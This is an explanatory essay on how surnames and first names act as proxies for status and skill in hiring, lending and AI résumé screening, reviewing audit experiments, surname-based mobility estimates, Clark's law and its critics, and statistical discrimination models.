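# Names as proxies for skill: how employers, lenders and AI systems use surnames, and whether this reinforces inequality

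## What a name can signal and how its effect is measured

Employers and lenders mostly judge people they have never met, using a few pages of facts. An applicant's name can hint at their ethnicity, class, caste or family standing, and some decision-makers use that hint to guess their ability. The name then serves as a proxy for traits they can't see, such as skill or reliability. The AI systems that now process many résumés and loan files receive the same names.

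Researchers can measure how a surname affects hiring by assigning surnames at random to made-up résumés and comparing how often employers call. If employers call applicants with one group of surnames more often over hundreds of openings, qualifications can't explain the difference. *Labor market discrimination in Delhi* (Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment of this kind, in which researchers sent 3,160 résumés with caste-linked surnames to 371 openings. For call-centre jobs, employers called applicants with upper-caste surnames more often than those with surnames that Indians link to the Other Backward Castes, an official category of disadvantaged groups for which India reserves some university places and public jobs. The experiment found no evidence of such a difference for software jobs.

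### What first names and surnames give away

Santavirta and Stuhler (2024), in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, attribute the information in surnames and first names to different sources. A surname can indicate status because children inherit it along with other things that affect their prospects. A first name is informative because parents of different status choose different names. It reflects the parents' status at the time of the birth, whereas a surname may reflect a distant ancestor's.

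Gender is among the clearest things a first name conveys, at least in English. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) contrasts Jill and Bill, which leave little doubt, with Lee, which leaves plenty. Much depends on the country. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that Italian parents tend to give the name Andrea to boys and German parents to girls, and that Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class. Age comes through as well. When Johfre (2020) tested how people perceive 228 American first names, most of the names strongly suggested an age, and the older-sounding ones struck people as white much more often than as black. (The guessed ages were a poor match for the true birth years of people with those names.)

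Most experimenters have used first names to convey ethnicity. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 experiment that much later work copies, Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were far more common among either Black or White babies in Massachusetts birth records. They then checked whether people in public places around Chicago associated each name with the intended race. People did for most names, but many did not identify Maurice and Jerome as African-American, even though the records showed them to be distinctively so, and the economists dropped both names.

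Surnames are more informative about ancestry. *Caste Aside?* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in northern India they indicate region, caste and religion. In Chile they can indicate class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) cites records of more than four million residents of Santiago, in which high-status surnames form their own cluster and concentrate in a few wealthy neighbourhoods. Such names are elite surnames, family names that people in a given country associate with wealth, high office or noble descent. The association depends on the country, so a recruiter in Ohio would presumably learn nothing from an elite Chilean surname. In a US experiment with large law firms, described by The Society Pages (2017), Lauren Rivera and Andras Tilcsik named their privileged applicants Cabot and their less privileged ones Clark.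 They also gave the two groups different hobbies, including sailing for the Cabots, so their study can't isolate the effect of the surname.

European last names used to describe the person who bore them, as in John the Short, but they lost that content once they became fixed and passed from parent to child. The University of Tübingen's *What's in a name* argues that first names grew more varied from the 17th century onwards to make up for the loss. Fixed surnames still linked people to a family, and that link is hard to shed. An Indian who wants a new surname must sign an affidavit, publish the change in two local newspapers and notify the official gazette in Delhi. Even then, Bhupatiraju and colleagues note, past school and university documents, which employers are likely to ask for, keep the old name. Many people in the state of Bihar use two surnames, a caste-neutral one for school and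 work and a traditional one for private life.

A first name is easier to change than a surname. *Racial Discrimination and White First Name Adoption* (2020) includes a group of fictitious Australian applicants who keep a Chinese surname but use a White first name.

Surnames help people identify caste, but people can often identify it without them. In *Identity Uncertainty* (2026), Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues paired upper-caste and lower-caste men in Uttar Pradesh for a day of data entry. Of the men who were told their partner's full name, 97% placed him in the right caste category. Men who were told only the first name were right 14 percentage points less often. Most of them still guessed correctly, because people talk, and clothes and speech also give hints.

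### One name, several signals

An experimenter who changes a name to change one trait usually changes others too. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected about 152,000 judgements of 1,000 names from more than 11,000 respondents in the United States. Respondents tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names were less educated, earned less and belonged to a lower social class. Stating the person's degree did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and White names, though an Ivy League degree made it much smaller.

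In their 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated the objection that employers were reacting to class rather than race. They looked up how educated the mothers of children with each first name were, and found little relationship with the callbacks the name received. Crabtree and colleagues answer that birth records are the wrong evidence, because recruiters act on impressions and Americans have a poor grasp of economic facts. That seems right, but it shows only that the birth records can't rule out class impressions as the cause of the callbacks, not that they were the cause. It is safest to read any name experiment as measuring the effect of everything the reader took from the name.

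Readers and software also get names wrong. Gautam and colleagues report a test that compared the output of tools that infer gender or race from names with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The tools misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean.

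### Belief and dislike

Economists separate two reasons why a recruiter might treat two names differently. In statistical discrimination, the recruiter knows too little about the individual and falls back on what they believe about the average of the group. A recruiter who thinks that applicants from a certain caste have, on average, weaker English may pass over one of them for a call-centre job without any ill will. In taste-based discrimination, the recruiter dislikes the group, or dislikes dealing with it, and would pass over the applicant even if certain that the two were equally able. (The belief in the first case need not be true. A recruiter can discriminate statistically on the basis of bad statistics.)

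An applicant gets no callback whether the recruiter dislikes their group or judges them by its average skill (statistical discrimination), so researchers try to tell the two apart indirectly. One way is to add information about the individual, since a recruiter who relies on group averages only for lack of anything better should rely on them less when the résumé is detailed. Another is to compare recruiters. *Evidence on Caste-Based Discrimination* (2011), another Indian study, found that the callback difference was particularly large where the recruiter was male or Hindu, which suggests that statistical discrimination was not the only cause. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Hindu recruiters might hold different beliefs about caste and skill from other recruiters, with dislike playing no part.

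### Sending the same application twice

Ordinary survey data can't show whether names matter. Two workers who look alike in census data may look quite different to an employer who has read their résumés, so a difference in their pay could come from something the data leave out. Older studies tried to solve this problem by sending pairs of trained actors to job interviews. But no two actors are exactly alike, and they know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave.

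A correspondence experiment avoids both problems by sending real employers or lenders written applications instead of people. The applications are fictitious and matched, differing only in a chosen trait, often the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones. They used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing schools and employers with local ones, so that nobody would recognise a real job seeker. For a typical advertisement, they sent two strong and two weak résumés, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one of the strong résumés and one of the weak ones. They collected employers' messages on a set of voicemail lines.

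The résumés had to differ in layout and detail, because an employer would notice receiving the same one twice. But names were assigned at random, so over nearly 5,000 résumés those differences were spread evenly across the names, and any remaining difference in callbacks must come from the names. This is the combined effect of first name and surname, since both varied. The White applicants had surnames such as Walsh and Baker, and the Black applicants had surnames such as Washington and Jones. The Delhi experiment, which reshuffled caste-linked surnames, comes closer to testing the surname itself.

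Researchers usually report the result as a callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive first responses, in percentage points. Suppose researchers send 1,000 applications under each of two surnames, and employers call back 90 applicants with one surname and 60 with the other. The callback rates are 9% and 6%, so the gap is 3 percentage points, but the favoured surname gets 50% more callbacks. Applicants with that surname send about 11 applications for each callback, while those with the other send about 17. If the rates were 60% and 57%, the gap would still be 3 points, but the favoured surname would get only about 5% more callbacks. Readers comparing two studies should therefore check which figure each one reports.

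### Testing a language model

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Because the training text mentions names alongside jobs, schools and neighbourhoods, the model can learn what a surname suggests. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This stage, called post-training, can change how the model uses what it learned about surnames.

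An employer can have a model score applications one at a time, choose between two, rank a set of them, or write summaries for a recruiter who may never open the originals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes hiring pipelines in which such a summary goes to a human recruiter or another AI system. In these pipelines, a name could affect the wording of the summary before anyone has made a decision about the applicant.

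The AI equivalent of a correspondence experiment is the name-swap audit, in which researchers give a system the same file under different names and compare the outputs. Unlike in a correspondence experiment, the files can be identical apart from the name, because a model that handles each request separately cannot detect the repetition. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real American job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first name and surname. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, using settings that made it always give its most probable answer.

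When the model answers "yes" to both candidates in a pair, or "no" to both, the name made no difference to that pair. The callback gap is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got through, minus the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, divided by the total number of pairs. A gap of zero doesn't prove that names were irrelevant, because they could change many decisions in each direction and the changes would cancel out.

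The decision effect is the change in a score or decision when only the name changes. Abdullah X measured it for surnames alone by attaching elite and common Chilean surnames to the same 192 invented profiles, and also ran each profile without a name. A smaller set of runs used rare surnames with no particular social standing. Elite surnames are often unusual, so without this control an auditor could mistake a reaction to an unusual name for a reaction to social standing.

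An audit's design can affect its result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites two studies that found this. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group shift a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the choice of cue can change even the direction of the measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that whether a model was asked to rate applicants or rank them had an effect comparable to that of the applicants' demographic group. An audit of how a model scores applicants is therefore weak evidence of how the same model ranks them.

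### Three separate questions

It takes separate evidence to show that a surname predicts income, that employers use it, and that their use of it explains why the rich stay rich.

The information surnames carry about a population can be measured by how well they predict income, schooling or occupation in records, without involving any employer. A language model's status association is a related but different matter. It is the model's tendency to link a surname with wealth, prestige or intelligence when someone asks about the name itself. A model may have such an association whether or not it is accurate.

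Only matched applications can properly test whether a name changes a decision. An employer may know what a surname suggests but ignore it or have better evidence. Similarly, across the eight models Abdullah X tested, how strongly a model associated surnames with status did not reliably predict how much the surname affected its decisions, though eight models are too few to settle how the two are related.

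**Do the changed decisions widen or preserve inequality?** A gap in callbacks may not become a gap in jobs, because an applicant whom one firm ignores may find equally good work at another. That option disappears if most firms respond to the surname in the same way. The results can also affect later decisions. The India Forum (2026) describes how a lender's algorithm can treat low incomes caused by past discrimination in hiring and promotion as evidence of poor creditworthiness. However, a gap can persist even when surnames are hidden. In the Uttar Pradesh experiment, the upper-caste man took the better-paid senior role in 60% of the pairs who knew each other's full names, despite similar ability, and hiding the surnames did not change that. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the men saw themselves, such as the upper-caste workers' greater confidence.

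## How much a surname predicts about the person who bears it

A researcher can measure how much information surnames carry using only a list of people with their surnames and an outcome such as income or schooling. Güell, Rodríguez Mora and Telmer (2014), in *The Informational Content of Surnames, the Evolution of Intergenerational Mobility*, worked out how to do this with a single census, mainly to study how far children inherit their parents' economic position.

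In a hypothetical society, every rich man starts with the surname Richmanson and every poor man with Poormanson, so the surname predicts status perfectly. If sons always have the same status as their fathers, it continues to do so. If the sons of both groups are equally likely to become rich, the surname no longer predicts status after one generation. Real societies fall between these two cases, so how well surnames predict status depends on how strongly sons inherit their fathers' status.

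### Real surnames against shuffled ones

The economists start with a regression that predicts each man's years of schooling from his age, his place of birth and his surname, with a separate term for every surname. Its R² is the share of the variation in schooling that it accounts for. Some of that share is due to chance, because the average schooling of three men with the same surname will be fairly close to each man's own, even if their families have nothing in common. If everybody had a unique surname, the fit would be perfect but meaningless.

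The informational content of surnames is the share of variation in an outcome that surnames explain beyond what chance would produce. To measure it, researchers run a regression with the men's real surnames, then run it again after shuffling the surnames at random among the men, keeping the number of bearers of each surname the same. They then subtract the second R² from the first.

Güell and colleagues applied this method to the 2001 census of Catalonia, using about 2.06 million Spanish-born men aged 25 or over, who had 30,610 surnames between them. The regression explained 29.55% of the variation in schooling with the real surnames and 26.53% with the shuffled ones, so surnames accounted for 3.02%. Part of this comes from regional origin, since native Catalan speakers have distinctive surnames and more schooling on average. Spaniards have a surname from each parent, so the economists could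 use the mother's to control for Catalan origin. They judged how Catalan a surname was by the share of its Spanish telephone lines that were in Catalonia. With this control, the father's surname accounted for 2.45% of the variation in schooling.

Rare surnames carry most of this information. Two men who share a surname with only a dozen others may well be cousins, whereas two men called Rodríguez are probably not close relatives, and the average Rodríguez is much like the average man. Among the half of the men with the least common surnames, the share rose to 3.7% with the control for Catalan origin and 4.2% without it. Surnames stay informative only if new ones keep appearing, through immigration, spelling changes or deliberate choice. Otherwise, male lines die out until only a few common, uninformative surnames are left.

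A share of 2 or 3% is compatible with strong inheritance. Güell and colleagues' model of how surnames and schooling pass down the generations reproduced the Catalan share only when the correlation between a father's schooling and his son's was about 0.6. A father's schooling can predict his son's well even when their surname predicts it poorly, because most people with the same surname are strangers or distant cousins.

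### What 2% means for two applicants

Suppose, as an illustration, that surnames explain 2% of the variance in some outcome, and that the outcome follows a bell curve with the same spread within each surname. If the average outcomes for two people's surnames differ by one standard deviation of all surname averages, the person whose surname has the higher average would have the better outcome about 54% of the time.

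Surname averages account for 2% of the variance in the outcome, so they have a standard deviation of √0.02, or about 0.14, in units of the outcome's own standard deviation. If two people's surnames are one such standard deviation apart, the person with the higher-status surname has an expected lead of 0.14. The other 98% of the variance is among people who share a surname, so the gap between two people's individual deviations from their surname averages has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.98), or 1.4. The expected lead is a tenth of that. On a bell curve, this puts the person with the higher-status surname ahead about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if surnames predicted nothing.

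In Catalonia, surnames explain 2.45% of the variation among men. If two men's surnames are one standard deviation apart on the scale of surname status, the man with the higher-status surname will be ahead about 54% of the time. That gap corresponds to roughly nine months of schooling, compared with a standard deviation of 4.6 years among all the men. For rarer surnames, which explain 4.2% of the variation, the chance is 56%. Elite surnames can be much more than one standard deviation from the average. But even with two surnames four standard deviations apart, if surnames explained 2% of the variation, the person with the higher-status one would be ahead only about 66% of the time, so guessing from surnames alone would be wrong about a third of the time.

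Some older records give larger shares. Santavirta and Stuhler used the same method on more than 14,000 men who had fought in the Finnish Civil War of 1918. Surnames explained 20.5% of the variation in the men's occupational status, or 14.7% after controls for birth year, region, ethnicity and the side they fought on. With similar controls, the share was 7% in a sample of American fathers and sons from around 1900 and 10% in a sample from Iowa between 1915 and 1940, though the Iowa figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. A share of 14.7% would raise the 54% in the example to 62%.

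These figures aren't directly comparable with the Catalan ones because they concern occupation instead of schooling, and much earlier generations. Santavirta and Stuhler also warn that results depend on how many people hold each surname, even where inheritance within families is equally strong. First names explained another part of the variation. In Finland, with controls, they accounted for 5.6% on their own and 16.9% together with surnames.

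### Clark's law of mobility

In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), the economic historian Gregory Clark made a much bolder claim about how long surname groups keep their position. He picked surnames that had once belonged mainly to people of high or low status and tracked the average status of everyone who bore them from one generation to the next. His American elite includes descendants of people with rare surnames who had graduated from Ivy League universities by 1850. His low-status groups include Native Americans and, more surprisingly, descendants of French colonial settlers.

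Clark's law of mobility is a single equation:

x(t+1) = b·x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is a family's underlying status in generation t, measured relative to the society's average, e is a random component, and b is the persistence rate. Clark puts b at 0.7 to 0.8 in every society and period he examined, including medieval England, modern Sweden and twentieth-century Chile. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (Torche and Corvalan, 2016) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as the usual range for parents and children. Because the rate applies again in each generation, a group keeps 42% of its original lead after three generations and 24% after five if b is 0.75, compared with 6% and 1% if b is 0.4.

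Clark argues that the usual estimates of how closely children resemble their parents in status are too low. Income, education and occupation are each a noisy indicator of a family's real standing (a professor may earn less than a plumber), and the noise makes parents and children look less alike than they are. Averaging over many people with the same surname cancels out the noise. Clark calls the underlying standing social competence, and suggests that families pass it on largely through their genes. If that were right, the average income of people with a surname would be evidence about their ability.

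### What the critics found

If Clark is right about noise, averaging over any kind of group should produce persistence of 0.7 to 0.8, but Solon (2018), in *What Do We Know So Far about Multigenerational Mobility?*, points out that it often doesn't. Studies that group Americans by their immigrant parents' country of origin, or by state of birth, typically find about 0.45. Using US tax records, Raj Chetty and colleagues found 0.42 for all surnames and about 0.35 for rare ones. But they found 0.81 when they used only the seven most common surnames, which they conjectured were especially closely tied to race or ethnicity.

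Combining several indicators of status should also remove noise. In American data, adding parents' education and occupation to their income raised the estimate only from 0.44 to 0.47. Solon accepts that any single indicator measures status imperfectly, but concludes that the evidence contradicts a universal law.

Torche and Corvalan show how such high figures can arise. The parent-child coefficient for a whole population is an average of the persistence of group averages and the persistence of individual differences within groups, weighted by how much of the variation in parents' income lies between and within the groups. They sorted 2,740 American men into 12 groups by ethnic origin and found persistence of 0.84 between groups, 0.29 within them and 0.39 overall. When they kept only the five groups of European origin, persistence between groups dropped to 0.30, slightly below the overall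 figure of 0.34.

The persistence of group averages depends heavily on which groups a researcher chooses, and Clark deliberately chose groups from the top and bottom of society. His method also treats a person's distance from the surname average as noise. Torche and Corvalan object that a Smith who earns more than other Smiths tends to have a child who does too. Averaging by surname removes this resemblance, which is part of what anyone studying mobility wants to measure.

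Solon uses invented numbers to show how Clark's surname results could be correct even if individuals are much more mobile than those results suggest. In the example, group averages persist at a rate of 0.8, individual differences within groups persist at 0.3, and 40% of the variation lies between groups. The parent-child correlation is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. But 40% is a very large share for surnames. With 3%, roughly the Catalan figure, the correlation is 0.315, barely above the 0.3 within groups. In such a society, surname averages could stay apart for many generations, but an employer would still learn little from an applicant's surname, because 97% of the variation is among people who share a surname.

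### Why name-based estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers build their samples. Santavirta and Stuhler had records linking sons directly to their fathers, so they could compute both the ordinary father-son estimate and the surname-based one for the same men. They found that the surname-based estimate depends heavily on whether a man's own father is among the people whose status is averaged for his surname. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) makes a similar comparison for American men aged 30 to 40 in the 1940 census, whose fathers appear in the 1920 census.

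The table gives the coefficients from three ways of predicting a son's occupational status. The 1920–1940 figures are from Del Pizzo and colleagues, and the others are from Santavirta and Stuhler.

| Records | From the father's own status | From a surname average that includes the father | From a surname average of (almost) only other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish veterans | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
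| United States, 1880–1900 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Iowa, 1915–1940 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| United States, 1920–1940 (5% sample) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Surname-based estimates depend heavily on whether the father is among the people averaged. Suppose a surname has only one bearer in the parents' generation. If he is the father, the method gives the father-son estimate, but if he is an uncle, it measures how closely nephews resemble uncles. Small samples also make surname averages unreliable, which lowers the estimates further. When Del Pizzo and colleagues computed the averages from the full 1920 census, their estimate rose to 0.59. None of these figures reaches 0.7, but they show that surname-based estimates can be well above or well below the father-son estimate for the same society.

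The last column is probably closest to a recruiter's position, since a recruiter may have an impression of other people with the applicant's surname but knows nothing about the applicant's father. Santavirta and Stuhler also tested whether the surname average helps predict a person's status once the father's own status is known. In Finland it did, and it carried up to about a fifth as much weight as the father's status. In the two American samples, its additional contribution was not distinguishable from zero.

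Where surname averages persist more strongly than individual families, Del Pizzo and colleagues explain this without assuming a general social competence. People with the same surname are mostly distant relatives, so they share only what lasts for many generations. If parents pass on a fifth of a trait, the correlation between a descendant's trait and an ancestor's falls below 0.01 after three generations, but if they pass on four-fifths, this takes more than twenty.

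They give grit as a hypothetical example of a short-lived trait, and where a family lives as an example of a long-lived one. In the census data, geography and race were among the most persistent characteristics they could observe, though the sample contained few African Americans. An employer presumably cares more about an applicant's grit than about the county their ancestors came from, but a surname predicts the county better than it predicts grit.

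### Santiago

Bro and Mendoza (2021), in *Surname affinity in Santiago, Chile*, used the 2012 electoral register, which lists about 4.65 million adults in the Chilean capital, and matched 3.7 million of them to a city block. Chileans have a surname from each parent, so each entry usually records a past union between two families. Bro and Mendoza linked two surnames if they occurred together at least 100 times as often as random pairing would produce. After removing surnames with few links, they ran an algorithm that finds clusters of surnames with many links to one another and few to the rest.

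It found nine clusters. One contains old upper-class surnames such as Edwards, Zañartu and Subercaseaux, another mixes Jewish surnames with aristocratic ones such as Errázuriz, and a third has many Palestinian surnames. These three had the highest average status, and their bearers are concentrated in the wealthy north-east of the city. The two lowest-status clusters consist mostly of surnames of the Mapuche, Chile's largest indigenous group, and their bearers live mainly in the north-west and the south. The upper-class surnames were also heavily over-represented in the Chilean congress, especially in the nineteenth century.

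Bro and Mendoza then divided the urban area into 621 equal squares and measured how varied the surnames were in each. Variety and average status had a correlation of 0.54, but variety hardly changed until about the 75th percentile of status and then rose sharply. The variety of surnames in Santiago therefore helps to identify the richest areas but does little to rank the others.

The register contains no incomes, so Bro and Mendoza gave each person the average status of their block. A live-in housekeeper on a rich block would count as rich. The clusters also cover only the 2,106 surnames that passed the filters, out of nearly 77,000. The study is good evidence that certain surnames indicate class in Santiago, which makes them useful for testing language models, but it is much weaker evidence of a particular resident's income.

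Marriage helps keep surnames informative. *Predicting affinity ties in a surname network*, a follow-up to the Santiago study, found that new links between surnames are highly predictable, as one would expect if families keep marrying within the same circles. In Catalonia, surnames predicted schooling better among younger men than among older ones, even though access to education had expanded enormously. Güell and colleagues found that the younger men's parents were also more similar to each other in education and regional origin, and suggest this as one reason.

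### Outcomes and skill

All these records describe outcomes: schooling, occupation, income or address. An employer who uses a surname as a proxy wants to know about skill, but the average income of people with that surname also reflects inherited property, relatives who can arrange a first job, and discrimination by employers.

Torche and Corvalan describe an extreme case from Chile. The Mapuche suffered war, famine and disease after the Spanish conquest, and lost land in the nineteenth century. The Chilean government gave subsidies and free land to German and French immigrants who arrived in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. There is evidence that the Mapuche have also faced discrimination in education and employment. The gap in average status between Mapuche and German surnames reflects all of this, so we can't tell from the gap how much of it, if any, is due to a difference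 in ability.

Schooling raises the same problem as income, even though it might seem closer to skill. Schools in Catalonia have taught almost entirely in Catalan since the early 1980s. Güell and colleagues list the advantage this gives native speakers, and discrimination against others, among the possible reasons why people of Catalan origin have more education. An applicant's education is also normally on the résumé, so a recruiter who has read it doesn't need the surname to guess at it. The Catalan figures don't show whether the surname predicts anything more about how well the applicant would do the job.

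## How using names as a guide to skill can sustain the gaps it reflects

An employer who has read a résumé may still give weight to the surname, because a résumé is an imperfect guide to skill. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps proposed a model of how much weight a rational employer would give to an applicant's group. Aigner and Cain restated and criticised it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). They wrote about race and sex, but the model works the same way if the group is people who share a surname.

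### The signal model

The employer can't see an applicant's true skill, q, but can see a test score, y, which equals skill plus an error:

y = q + u

The error u is zero on average and unrelated to skill. Skill follows a bell curve around the group's average, α. To predict skill from the score, the employer needs the slope of a regression of q on y, which is their covariance divided by the variance of y. Because the error is unrelated to skill, the covariance is simply the variance of skill, and the variance of the scores is the variance of skill plus the variance of the error. The slope is therefore

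γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

An applicant with an average score for the group should have average skill for the group. For every point above or below that, the employer's estimate moves by γ:

expected skill = α + γ(y − α) = (1 − γ)α + γy

γ is 1 if the test is perfect, so the employer ignores the group average, and 0 if the score is pure noise, so the employer relies on the group average alone.

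Suppose that people called Hale have an average skill of 60, people called Mott have an average of 50, and skill has a variance of 100 within each surname. A Hale and a Mott both score 70 on a test, and the employer hires anyone whose expected skill is at least 62. If the test error also has a variance of 100, the weight on the score, γ, is 0.5, and the surname average gets the other half. Expected skill is then 65 for the Hale and 60 for the Mott, so the employer hires only the Hale. With a better test, whose error has a variance of 25, γ is 0.8. Expected skill is then 68 for the Hale and 66 for the Mott, so the employer hires both.

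| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected skill of a Hale who scores 70 | 65 | 68 |
| Expected skill of a Mott who scores 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Score a Hale needs to reach the cutoff | 64 | 62.5 |
| Score a Mott needs to reach the cutoff | 74 | 65 |
| Share of all Hales who get through | 39% | 41% |
| Share of all Motts who get through | 4% | 9% |

Only the Hale gets through with the weaker test, but both do with the better one. The surname matters less with the better test because the employer multiplies the 10-point difference between the averages by 1 − γ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The last two rows show that the Motts gain most from a better test. 42% of Hales and 12% of Motts really have a skill of 62 or more, so the weaker test does the Hales little harm but shuts out most of the Motts who are good enough.

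The example exaggerates the effect a surname can have. Its 10-point gap is a full standard deviation of skill, but in Catalonia, surnames one standard deviation apart in status differed by only about a sixth of a standard deviation in schooling. A skill gap of that size would change the employer's estimate by less than a point, even with the weaker test.

Aigner and Cain don't regard this case as economic discrimination, since each group's average pay would match its average productivity. They attribute unequal averages mostly to what happens before people reach the labour market, such as worse schooling. But they admit that equally skilled individuals fare differently. If a Hale and a Mott both have a true skill of 70, then with γ at 0.5 the employer will on average estimate their skill at 65 and 60. Aigner and Cain call this kind of inequality "profoundly disturbing", but take some comfort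 that it should shrink as employers learn more about their workers.

A gap can also arise between groups with the same average skill if the test is less reliable for one of them. If people with each surname averaged 60 but Motts' test scores were unrelated to their skill, the employer would estimate every Mott at 60 and hire none, though 42% would be good enough. Aigner and Cain thought it realistic to assume that tests were less reliable for minorities, because American college entrance tests predicted Black students' grades less well than White students'.

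If employers use names as the formula implies, a name should matter less when the rest of the application is more informative. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, found this pattern when they sent fictitious applications to American car companies. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with distinctively White names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants who listed one relevant job, the rates were 31% and 27%, so the gap fell from 12.4 points to 4. This fits the signal model, but it doesn't rule out dislike, since a prejudiced manager might make exceptions for people who have proved themselves. It would count against the model if the effect of a name stayed the same however much the employer knew, or was larger than the real difference in averages could justify.

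The signal model can explain why a skilled Mott loses out. But employers' decisions have no effect on the group averages in this model, so it can't explain why Motts as a group would stay behind.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents a model in which workers' skill depends on how they expect employers to treat them. Two groups start out identical, but one can end up less skilled because employers expect it to be.

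In one version, workers decide whether to train for a better job before they apply. Employers can't see who has trained, but they see the result of a test, which can be a pass, a fail or unclear. Suppose the job is worth £10,000 to whoever gets it. The cost of training varies from person to person, spread evenly between almost nothing and almost £10,000, and the spread is the same for Hales and Motts. On the test, 40% of trained people pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained people fail and 20% get an unclear result. Hiring an untrained person costs the employer three times what a trained one brings in, so the employer wants to be at least 75% sure that an applicant is trained.

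Suppose employers hire Hales whose results are unclear. A Hale who trains is certain to get the job, and one who doesn't has a 20% chance. Training is therefore worth £8,000, and the 80% of Hales who can train for less than that do so. Of the Hales with unclear results, 92% have trained, so employers are right to hire them.

Now suppose employers turn away Motts with unclear results. Training then raises a Mott's chance of the job from zero to 40%. This makes the training worth only £4,000, so only 40% of Motts train. Among Motts with unclear results, 67% have trained, which is below the 75% threshold, so employers see no reason to change their policy. Their belief that fewer Motts are qualified is accurate only because they act on it.

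An employer who understood this still couldn't close the skill gap alone. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's policy barely affects how much they gain from training. The argument also depends on employers sharing the same beliefs and on workers knowing how employers will treat them. That seems plausible for surnames that mark caste or ethnicity, but less so for rare surnames that few recruiters recognise.

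The cycle breaks if employers become optimistic enough. In the example, if they came to believe that more than half of Motts had trained, they would start trusting unclear results, and the share who train would rise to 80%. A better test can also break the cycle. If only 20% of trained people and 10% of untrained people got unclear results, 80% of Motts would train even under the strict policy. There would then be an 89% chance that a Mott with an unclear result had trained, so employers would no longer have a reason to be strict.

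Coate and Loury point out that a law requiring employers to treat equal results equally would also work, but only if a regulator could see everything the employer saw. They examine a cruder rule requiring employers to appoint the same share of each group. This sometimes ends the stereotype, but in the example it would make matters worse if Motts were less than about 19% of the workforce. Employers would find it cheapest to leave their policy towards Hales alone and appoint Motts who had failed the test. Fewer Motts would then train, since they could expect to get the job without training. The share of Motts who train would settle at 20%, half of what it was before the rule, with employers appointing three-quarters of the Motts who failed.

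Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) tested a gentler policy, hiring subsidies, in laboratory experiments with simple hiring decisions. They first created conditions in which firms discriminated statistically, then subsidised firms for hiring the disadvantaged workers. The subsidies almost eliminated the discrimination, but it mostly returned to its original level after they ended, partly because beliefs were slow to change. Long-lasting subsidies had somewhat longer-lived effects. The experiments show that people can fall back into such a cycle, but they do not measure how often this happens in real labour markets.

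Workers' beliefs can also keep the cycle going. *Complementary Bias*, by the economists Ashley Craig and Roland Fryer, presents a model in which either workers or firms can sustain a gap, so policies aimed at only one side fail. No other policy in the model does better than a kind of insurance, in which the government offers a job to any rejected applicant it believes is qualified.

Aigner and Cain had already raised an objection to an earlier self-confirming model, by Michael Spence. Workers who know they are capable have a reason to offer employers a deal, such as lower pay in return for a lower entry requirement. If enough of them did so, employers would discover their mistake. Coate and Loury's model excludes such deals by fixing the pay for each job. Minimum wages and standard pay scales have a similar effect in practice, but the objection partly holds where pay is flexible and trial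 periods are common.

To confirm the mechanism, researchers would need to see people with a certain surname train less when they expect employers to hold them to a stricter standard, and more when employers relax it. Lower training alone isn't enough evidence, because worse schools or less money could also explain it. If training didn't change with how employers treated the name, the theory would be wrong about that case.

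### Mistaken beliefs

In both models, employers end up with accurate beliefs about group averages. But an employer might believe that Motts average 40 when they really average 50. With γ at 0.5, the employer would then estimate the skill of a Mott who scores 70 at 55 instead of 60.

A researcher who knew the true average would find that employers marked Motts down by five points more than the facts justified, and might mistake the excess for dislike. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that, more generally, discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs can look like taste-based discrimination, accurate statistical discrimination or a mixture of the two. They reviewed the empirical economics literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs, although most discussed the difference between taste-based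 and statistical discrimination.

The distinction between mistaken belief and dislike matters for policy because accurate information can correct a mistake but may not reduce dislike. To identify a mistake, a researcher has to ask employers what they believe about a group and compare their answers with the facts. If employers stop treating the name differently after receiving accurate figures, mistaken belief was probably the cause. If they accept the figures but still treat the name differently, there is another cause.

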